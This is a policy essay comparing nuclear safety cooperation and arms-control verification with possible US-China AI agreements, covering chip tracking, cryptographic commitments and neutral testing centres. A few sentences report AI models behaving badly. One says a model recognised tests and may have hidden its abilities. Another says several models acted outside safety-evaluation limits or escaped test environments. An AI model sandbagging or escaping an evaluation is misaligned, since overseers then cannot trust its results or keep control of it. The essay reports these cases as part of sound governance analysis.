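Fukushima is the strongest evidence against the system. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Japanese plant and led to the destruction of three reactors. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known that a tsunami could disable the pumps and damage the core. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger but did not make it act.

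Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the country had accepted the convention's rule on separating the two. An IAEA team reviewed the regulator in 2007 and judged it effectively independent, but suggested that the law make this clearer. The foreign experts had examined the weakness that the inquiry later blamed, but were too polite or too trusting to call it serious.

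Japan replaced its regulator after the Fukushima accident. WANO cut the time between reviews from six years to four and began giving chief executives a number that ranks their performance, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. States changed the international rules much less. Switzerland proposed a binding requirement to improve existing plants, but the United States objected, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Trevor Findlay, a researcher who studied the IAEA, thought governments had missed the chance to give the agency a bigger role (Nuclear Engineering International's *Managing expectations*). By contrast, aviation and shipping treaties oblige states to follow standards and undergo regular audits, as Decker and Rauhut point out.

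### Safety information and security information

Nuclear states could share so much about safety because they kept it separate from two other subjects, protecting plants from attackers and making fuel that could also go into a bomb. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety lets each party protect information on national security and physical protection. It covers only civil power plants on land, so a party doesn't have to report on how it runs a naval reactor or a uranium enrichment plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting countries after India's 1974 nuclear test, asks its members for restraint in selling fuel-making technology.

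The examples below are typical of how the field divides information.

| Subject | Usually shared | Usually restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Why emergency generators fail to start | Which equipment an attacker would need to destroy |
| Plant staff | Training methods and common mistakes | Guards' numbers, routes and weapons |
| Fuel | How fuel rods crack or leak in a reactor | How to enrich uranium or separate plutonium |

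The division is hardest to maintain in the first row, because the same equipment protects a plant from accidents and from attacks. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for an explosion or fire that destroyed a large part of the site. Plants obtained portable pumps and worked out how to cool the fuel without normal power. The commission kept the details confidential, since a terrorist could use them to choose what to attack.

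A nuclear plant that has lost power needs much the same help whether the cause is a bomb or a tsunami. American officials told Japan's nuclear regulator about measures for such an emergency, including extra pumps, but the regulator did not pass them on to TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant. Japan's parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed them on and TEPCO had acted. The measures might still have failed, because the tsunami could have wrecked the extra pumps too. TEPCO could have used the information but did not get it, partly because officials had classed it as a security matter.

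Export controls caused a different problem at China's Taishan plant in 2021. CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that helped build the plant, had asked the US government for permission to use American technical help after fuel rods began leaking gas into the cooling water. The United States had restricted exports to the plant's main owner, which it accused of seeking nuclear technology for military use. Framatome warned of an "imminent radiological threat" in its request, but China's regulator said only about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged. If the law allows help only in an emergency, a company has to exaggerate a small problem or wait for it to grow.

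### What carries over to AI companies

Reactor operators shared a reputation, so an accident at one plant could hurt them all. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes an American nuclear executive saying "we sink or swim together". A year later, an accident in Japan led Germany to speed up the closure of its own reactors. Operators also had little to lose by helping foreign operators, because a power company in Ohio doesn't lose customers when a plant in Ukraine runs better.

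This is only partly true of AI companies. A catastrophe could turn governments against the whole industry, but after a smaller accident customers can move to a competitor. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model midway through its July investigation. American and Chinese developers compete for many of the same customers, so each might expect to gain from the other's embarrassment.

Reactor designs also change slowly. A plant may run for 40 years or more, so a lesson about a faulty valve stays useful for decades. AI models change so fast that a review that took six months to prepare could begin after the developer had replaced the model. Reviewers could avoid this problem by examining the laboratory instead of the model, much as WANO's teams examine maintenance, training and emergency plans. How engineers isolate an agent and who can stop a test should matter for several generations of models.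 Such a team looks for weaknesses like OpenAI's failure to act on early warning signs before the July attack.

The largest difference between reactor safety and AI safety is that advice on running a reactor safely seldom helps anyone build a bomb. The two aren't entirely separate, since the Chernobyl design grew out of reactors that made plutonium for Soviet weapons. But a government can usually discuss pumps and operator training without discussing enrichment, which happens in another plant. In alignment training, safety is rarely so easy to separate from dangerous capabilities, so the nuclear approach suits AI incident reports and laboratory procedures much better than it suits alignment training.

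So far the AI incidents of 2026 have not had the effect that Chernobyl had. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states had a treaty that listed what to report and required a permanent contact point. Almost five months after the July attack, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel but have not published what would trigger its use or who the contacts are. The attack may have made the channel more urgent, but it can't be the only cause, because the leaders had already discussed an AI dialogue in May. The attack also gave China much less reason to demand information than Chernobyl gave Sweden, because the agents' developer and their best-known victim were both American.

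Three Mile Island is a closer comparison. That accident also happened within one country, and American power companies responded within nine months by founding the institute that later became WANO's model. AI companies don't yet seem to have a body that regularly sends one company's engineers to inspect another's laboratory. The closest equivalent after the July attack was the analysis by METR and Redwood Research. Unlike WANO's reviewers, they published their findings, but they examined only a single week that OpenAI had chosen.

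## Checking a shared rule without revealing secrets

WANO's reviewers visit reactors whose owners want advice, so they don't have to look for cheating. Rival governments that promise each other safer AI are in a harder position, because each will want evidence that the other is keeping its word. Verification, which means checking that another party keeps a commitment, strongly affects which rules rivals can share. A rule that nobody can check is easy to accept, since a state can break it without consequences. But checking a demanding rule may reveal to a rival what the rule was meant to protect. For example, a company that has to prove it guards its model weights may have to show foreign inspectors how it guards them.

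### Why checking can defeat a deal

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The argument has four premises:

1. A state will accept a rule that costs it something only if it would probably notice its rival breaking the rule.
2. To notice, it needs information about what the rival is doing.
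3. Some of that information would help it against the rival even if the rival had kept the rule.
4. The rival will refuse to reveal information if this would harm it more than the agreement would benefit it.

A deal is possible only if inspectors can learn enough to expose cheating without learning more than the inspected state will tolerate. Suppose inspectors need a developer's training code to tell whether it has broken a rule, but the developer's government would rather have no rule than hand over the code. The two governments then can't reach a deal, even if both would be better off keeping the rule. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare.

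The argument is valid, but its first and third premises don't always hold. The first is false for measures a state would take anyway, because that state loses nothing if its rival cheats. The third depends on what the inspectors look at. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in a post that a scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Arms control negotiators got around the third premise several times by choosing carefully what to count.

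### What arms control counted

In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, including 1,054 American and roughly 1,600 Soviet launchers on land. Each side counted the other's silos from satellites instead of sending inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads inside the missiles, which satellites couldn't see. Over the following decade, the United States and the Soviet Union each added thousands of warheads, largely by putting several on one missile, so even an accurate count of launchers mattered less every year. A treaty that counts AI chips could have the same problem if developers keep getting more out of each chip.

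The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation and inspectors don't need an exact count. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later.

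American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, which still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), they couldn't enter the factory, but they could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it. This let them tell the two missiles apart while learning little about how the Soviets built them.

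Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, about enough for a first bomb. Inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements, and monitor the material between visits with cameras and seals. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities and has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

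This system mostly checked what states had declared. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly but where they saw only the declared buildings. The agency gained wider access under a protocol adopted in 1997. The treaty also exempts the recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspection, so it is a poor precedent for a deal in which the United States and China would inspect each other's most advanced work.

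### The box with two lights

Warheads are the hardest case. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead can measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal the design. An information barrier solves this problem by sealing the detector and a simple computer inside a box. The computer compares the measurements with agreed values, then turns on a green light for yes or a red one for no. In 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a device to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. It checked, among other things, whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a set amount.

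Neither side trusts a box built by the other. The host fears that the inspectors' box would secretly record the measurements, while the inspectors fear that the host's box would always show green. One solution is to design the box together, make several copies, and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. British and Norwegian scientists spent years on a joint prototype. No arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to check warheads. Even a green light doesn't prove that an object is a warhead, since a suitable lump of plutonium might also pass the test.

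### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992.

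Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, neither side could easily have shown that it wasn't cheating.

States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections were plausible, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell them apart will learn a lot about the vaccine.

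AI is more like biology than like missiles in this respect, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, and nothing about the building that houses them shows which. But AI chips are much harder to make than bacteria, so most verification proposals start with the chips.

### Counting chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that states are using their declared computing power as they say, and that no large amount of undeclared computing power exists. The Iraqi case suggests that the second task will be harder.

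New chips are fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips and follow them to their data centres.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres for only about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

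Larger data centres are easier to find by satellite. Researchers measure their size in H100-equivalents (the H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip). A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a state trying to hide a site might also conceal a larger one.

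At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in California's law. Secretly training a model at that threshold would therefore require a site that satellites could probably find. A training run with a tenth as many operations would need only 1,000 chips for the same four months, and satellites probably couldn't find a site that small. Kaplan has said that some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so satellites may miss some frontier training runs. A developer might also spread a training run over several small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical.

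### Records of what the chips did

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they need to know what it has been used for. One method uses cryptographic commitments. The developer runs a file through a formula that produces a short string of characters. The string reveals nothing useful about the file, but changing even one word of the file would produce a different string. During training, the developer gives inspectors the strings for its code, its data and saved versions of the model. If a dispute arises later, the developer has to produce files that match those strings.

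Inspectors could then pick a random stretch of the training run, have a trusted computer repeat it, and see whether it produces the same model. Power meters could help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the site did. But Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun.

Both sides must trust whatever produces the strings. Some leading AI chips already have security features, called confidential computing, that can produce them, but nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials might suspect an American chip of containing a hidden switch, just as Pakistani officials suspected an American lock.

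Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices on the network cables. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together. Several months of focused work might be enough to design and install them, whereas new features on the chips themselves would take years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. The design is still schematic, so this part of the field seems to be at an early stage.

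### Testing a model without taking it away

The AI version of the box with two lights is a neutral data centre that both sides build, guard and maintain. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the inspecting state sends in its secret test questions. The computers run the test and release only the result, so neither side sees the other's material. The commitments show that the model is the one the developer trained.

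If this kind of check worked, it would change the conclusion about sharing some of the most sensitive practices. An American agency could test a Chinese model with its biology questions without China learning the questions or the United States getting the model's weights. Both countries would get most of the benefit of sharing the test and avoid most of the exposure.

Even in a secure building, the inspecting state could disguise a program for stealing the weights as a test, so the developer needs a way to check the test without reading the questions. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what its owner claims. A secure building also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is in a test and hiding what it can do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro recognised Concordia AI's tests and might have hidden what it could do.

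Bucknall and colleagues mention early proofs of concept that keep test data private during an evaluation. A neutral centre that two hostile governments would trust is a much larger project, and Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for one still needs research. In their July 2025 report, they judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. Neither government has since announced anything that suggests such an effort has started.

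### Inspectors and informers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips. On-site inspection has a domestic precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

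Inspectors also notice things they didn't come to see. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an inspector sent only to count chips could learn what security systems a site uses and where its hardware is vulnerable. An inspector from a third country might worry the host less than one from its rival, but the host would still have to trust that country with its secrets.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes nearly ready to use but not certain to work, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Pasechnik's defection is encouraging, but it came well over a decade after the Soviet Union broke its promise not to develop biological weapons, and a warning that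 late would be almost worthless at the current speed of AI development.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combine most of these methods in a full draft treaty. The Californian institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some developers were already using in 2025. Its verification rules are worth studying separately from the institute's aim, because few other proposals are so specific.

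Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. It would update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine all the code and data there but not remove any of it. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

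Letting Chinese inspectors read American training code would normally be unacceptable. The draft reduces the exposure by allowing only approved, known techniques in the training runs they inspect, so the code should contain few new ideas. A milder agreement that let companies keep innovating would expose more new ideas, so in this respect a loose limit can be harder to check than a strict one.

The limit of 16 chips is far below what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten consider clusters of 10,000 chips mostly detectable. To find smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues rely on each country's police and sales records, with foreign inspectors overseeing the search. This should work against private owners, but less well against a government hiding chips itself.

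The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which would start with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. A Chinese veto would still give Washington some information, and the draft leaves both countries free to use their own intelligence agencies.

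### Better software on a few chips

Counting chips doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to use them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the software innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

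These innovations also weaken the rest of the system by reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year, so a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a fall of about sixfold each year, which would shorten the time to about 15 months. A treaty's threshold might therefore be detectable when the treaty begins but too low to detect soon after inspections start.

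Still, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers trying to advance the frontier eventually need a big cluster. This gives inspectors a second chance to find unfamiliar methods, by checking training runs on declared clusters. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for this research, which makes interviews and whistleblowers more useful. But because copies of a model don't defect, that advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research.

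Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from automated reviews of code to sting operations, but is unsure how well they would work together. Some, such as monitoring researchers' computers, would be alarming in any country. A baseline that only requires developers to test their models and add safeguards wouldn't need most of these checks, because it doesn't forbid research. Software progress would still affect it, because more developers could build dangerous models without anyone knowing that those models had to be tested.

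### Why rivals could build the tools together

Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols and verification research as the two most suitable areas for joint work. Their main reason for choosing verification is that it usually confirms a claim someone has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing a training run used doesn't make the resulting model better. The two sides can also agree in advance exactly what a tool will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution.

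Working together also makes the tools more useful, because neither government is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons take effect in 1990, 16 years after the two countries signed it.

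Some verification methods could expose sensitive information. Developing verification features for chips may require detailed knowledge of how the chips work, and some mathematical methods for proving that a system behaves as intended could reveal abilities its developer didn't know about. American and Chinese engineers would do better to start with network devices and sealed cameras, which require neither detailed chip knowledge nor these mathematical methods.

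### Which baseline rules are easiest to check

The table ranks some candidate rules for a US-China baseline from easiest to hardest to check. The ranking is a judgement about conditions in December 2026.

| | Rule | What a rival can check now | What a full check would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and what it promises | Company records showing that staff follow it |
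| 2 | Put safeguards on released models | How the model responds, if the rival can use it | Access to closed models |
| 3 | Warn of AI incidents that cross borders | Attacks that its own victims notice | The developer's logs |
| 4 | Test for weapons risks before release | Whether the company published a result | A rerun of the test in a neutral data centre |
| 5 | Protect model weights from theft | Little beyond published policies | Inspection of the defences |
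| 6 | Keep unreleased models under control | Whether large data centres exist | Records from every cluster, including secret ones |
| 7 | Keep humans in charge of nuclear and major military decisions | Almost nothing | Access to military command systems |

The second rule is much easier for the United States to check than for China. American testers can download most leading Chinese models and attack them as often as they like. CAISI has done this with DeepSeek's models. The best American models are closed, and their developers generally don't offer them in China. If Washington wants a rule on safeguards that Beijing can check too, it will have to allow some testing of American models, perhaps with a cap on the number of questions to prevent distillation.

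Testing before release could move up the list most. Checking it now depends on trust, but a neutral data centre would give something close to a yes or no answer. This seems the best reason to start building one.

Human control of military decisions will probably remain the hardest rule to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. Satellites can't detect an officer's approval, and no military will let its rival watch how it makes decisions in a crisis. Yet the firmest promise the United States and China have made about AI, the Lima statement of 2024, is about human control. That promise was probably easier to make because neither side would have to prove it was keeping it.

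## Whether a baseline can grow into deeper standards

Washington and Beijing have accepted a few general rules and a line for warning each other of AI incidents. Practices that would do more for safety, such as a common test for weapons risks, need more trust or better checks than the two governments have now. Some people want to build on the small agreements one at a time, some would stop there, and others want democracies to set demanding standards first and let rivals join later. China, Pakistan and several other countries insist that new safety rules must not cut them off from the technology.

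### Small steps first

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the steps that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed there. States would start with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then build systems for evaluating frontier models and checking each other's commitments. Finally, they would adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for reporting incidents that matter to global security.

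The case for this order depends on three claims:

1. Rivals want some of the same narrow rules, so they can agree on those without trusting each other.
2. Keeping a small agreement produces something a larger one needs, such as contacts, shared definitions, tools for checking, or evidence that the other side keeps its word.
3. A state that is cheated on a small agreement loses little.

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described why agreements can be easier to keep when they are divided into small steps. Suppose two people each promise a large gift to charity on condition that the other gives too. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they split the gifts into many small instalments, each risks only a small sum to test the other, and neither wants to end the series by cheating. But this works only while each can see that the other has paid. A rival can't easily see what a developer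 does with an unreleased model, so it makes sense that Amodei puts checking before common testing standards.

Several American and Chinese experts similarly recommend starting with limited cooperation. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, proposes an emergency line, a working group and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI. That phrase comes from a Chinese state television post, which asked the United States to separate real threats from technological competition. The definition would start narrow and could widen later. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and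 expand from there. At the event where Chan spoke, Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test.

Sun Chenghao recommends regular discussions between officials and technical experts, in addition to the contacts and incident categories he wants for the channel. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that Zhou Bo, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua University, would then move on to common rules if possible.

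The United States and China also share a recent problem. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, like models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation this year. Engineers in Beijing and San Francisco could therefore compare how models get out of test environments. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks the United States could greatly influence China just by being open about what it has observed and how it is responding.

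A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be a less informative first step. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means, so a new ban would add little unless it also specified what developers must test and block. In September 2025 Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention with an "AI verification system", which Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls an unexpected political opening. But Trump promised to use AI to check compliance with a weapons treaty, not to let anyone check AI.

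The main weakness of small steps is that seeing a state keep an easy promise is poor evidence that it will keep a hard one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. A sincere rival would keep an easy promise 95 percent of the time, and an opportunist 90 percent of the time, because keeping it takes almost no sacrifice. Seeing the rival keep the promise would raise the state's estimate that it is sincere from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. If the promise were hard to keep, so that a sincere rival kept it 90 percent of the time and an opportunist 30 percent, seeing it kept would raise the estimate to 75 percent. In the three years since the Bletchley Declaration, nobody can have learned much about either country from its compliance with the declaration.

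Supporters can reply that small steps are useful even if they build no trust, because they prepare states for a crisis. States wrote the nuclear accident treaty within months of Chernobyl partly because they already had voluntary guidelines to work from. A named contact and an agreed definition of an AI incident could similarly save time after a serious accident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, says in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". This reply seems stronger than the claim that small steps build trust, but it means that progress may come in jumps after accidents rather than steadily.

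So far, the agenda has grown faster than the commitments. By November, Bessent expected the talks to cover testing before release. But as of 17 November, public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Stopping at the baseline

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg reports that two days later Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the matter exactly where it was, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to the Chinese state news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).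 Bessent has said that the United States can't pause because China won't.

These statements oppose controls and slowdowns more than they oppose exchanges between engineers. The rest of the argument comes from people who favour strict export controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), who was Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's leaders want dominance over critical technologies, not coexistence. He called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and he accused Chinese laboratories of free-riding on American research through distillation. His recommendations concern chips and chipmaking tools, but someone who accepts his premises will be suspicious of safety exchanges too.

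On this view, leadership in AI will largely determine military and economic power, and China will use whatever it learns to catch up. Safety methods often improve the product too, and every meeting gives intelligence officers an opportunity to spy. The United States should therefore accept warnings and general rules, which reveal little, and refuse the rest. The history of training on human feedback supports the claim that safety methods can improve products, and the collapse of the nuclear laboratory exchange in 1999 shows that suspicion of spying can end cooperation.

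One objection is that without talks, American intelligence would also learn less about Chinese AI. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument to make in Washington, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it a reason to send diplomats to the talks and keep the engineers at home.

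Supporters of the baseline could also answer that the United States can learn without an exchange by downloading and testing most leading Chinese models. China can't do the same with the best American models, so it would probably gain more from a detailed exchange. This argument is fair for test results and methods, but much weaker for findings about how models fail, because those mostly help a rival avoid the same accident.

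The Center for American Progress takes nearly the opposite position on alignment. It wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, and suggests that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese open-weight models could become safer. It assumes that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage. ChatGPT's success suggests that training methods, at least, can give one, so the proposal is more convincing for research on failures and for controls outside the model.

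### Democracies first

In June 2026, three months before his Security Council speech, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a different route, in which democracies would form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking equipment freely within it, and jointly deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies would face compatible standards everywhere.

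Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate demanding domestic rules. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. A government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries prepared to meet its standards in return for the benefits, ideally until the whole world had joined.

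Amodei assumes that countries with similar values can share more, and that outsiders will want the coalition's chips and trade badly enough to change their behaviour. He also assumes that the coalition can stay ahead while it waits for them to change. Part of this plan already exists in Pax Silica, the Trump administration's initiative with partner countries on the AI supply chain, though it deals mainly with materials, chips and investment rather than safety tests.

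Amodei's June essay and September speech are compatible, since a country could share deeply with allies and narrowly with rivals at the same time. He seems to want both. In another September essay, he argued for keeping the chip restrictions on China but also wrote that pacing AI development globally "will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. The combination may be coherent as policy and still make the talks harder, because it asks China to cooperate while denying it chips.

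Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Tokyo, makes the best case against a closed coalition in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He points out that a biological weapon made with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. He argues that inspectors need access to the places where the dangers are, including those outside the coalition, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections included rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in AI capability.

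The terms of entry could also easily keep China from ever joining the coalition. China could adopt a test for biological risks without changing how it is governed, but to meet Amodei's condition on repression, the Communist Party would have to give up much of the surveillance and censorship it relies on. A coalition that wanted China to adopt its safety standards would separate them from its political conditions.

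Defenders of the coalition can reply that a rival may copy a standard without joining the group that wrote it. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a partial precedent. Seven Western-aligned countries set it up in 1987 to limit exports of missiles and their parts. Russia joined in 1995. China promised in the early 1990s to follow the main guidelines, but it has not joined, and the United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies over missile-related exports. The case suggests that a rival can adopt a rule made by allies but may not follow it reliably.

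### Safety rules and access to technology

Many governments outside the two leading powers worry less about which safety rules are best than about who will lose from them. Pakistan's delegation told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal weight on development and security. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own AI controls, and wanted any talks to be between governments and based on consensus. Russia is more concerned with sovereignty than with access to technology, but it is just as suspicious of rules written by a few companies or a Western coalition.

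Rules are a burden to follow, and the countries with the strongest AI companies usually write them. Roytburg observes that only a few well-funded companies could easily do the extensive testing that OpenAI and Anthropic want. Poorer countries did little to create the dangers but will suffer if AI attacks hospitals or helps start an epidemic. The argument is that these countries should not have to accept new duties unless they also get useful models, training and the means to defend themselves.

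Cyber defence is probably the best example. Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Mythos reached organisations in only 15 countries. A hospital in Karachi may face the same attackers as one in Boston without access to the same protection. A rule that limits dangerous cyber models to approved users would be easier for Pakistan to accept if Pakistani hospitals could apply for approval.

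Chinese state television made a related demand in a post that the Center for American Progress discusses. It asked Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies before asking China to restrict its own. The think tank replies that this condition is mostly met already. Several American states are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the administration's voluntary review of new models exempts Chinese open-weight ones, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese models do. But the administration has not published the review's rules, which gives Beijing reasonable grounds to complain.

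When states trade access for safety, the access itself may create the danger. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Open weights are harder to control than a reactor because nobody can inspect every copy. China's appeal to openness is also selective, since its draft export list would restrict or ban transfers of several AI technologies.

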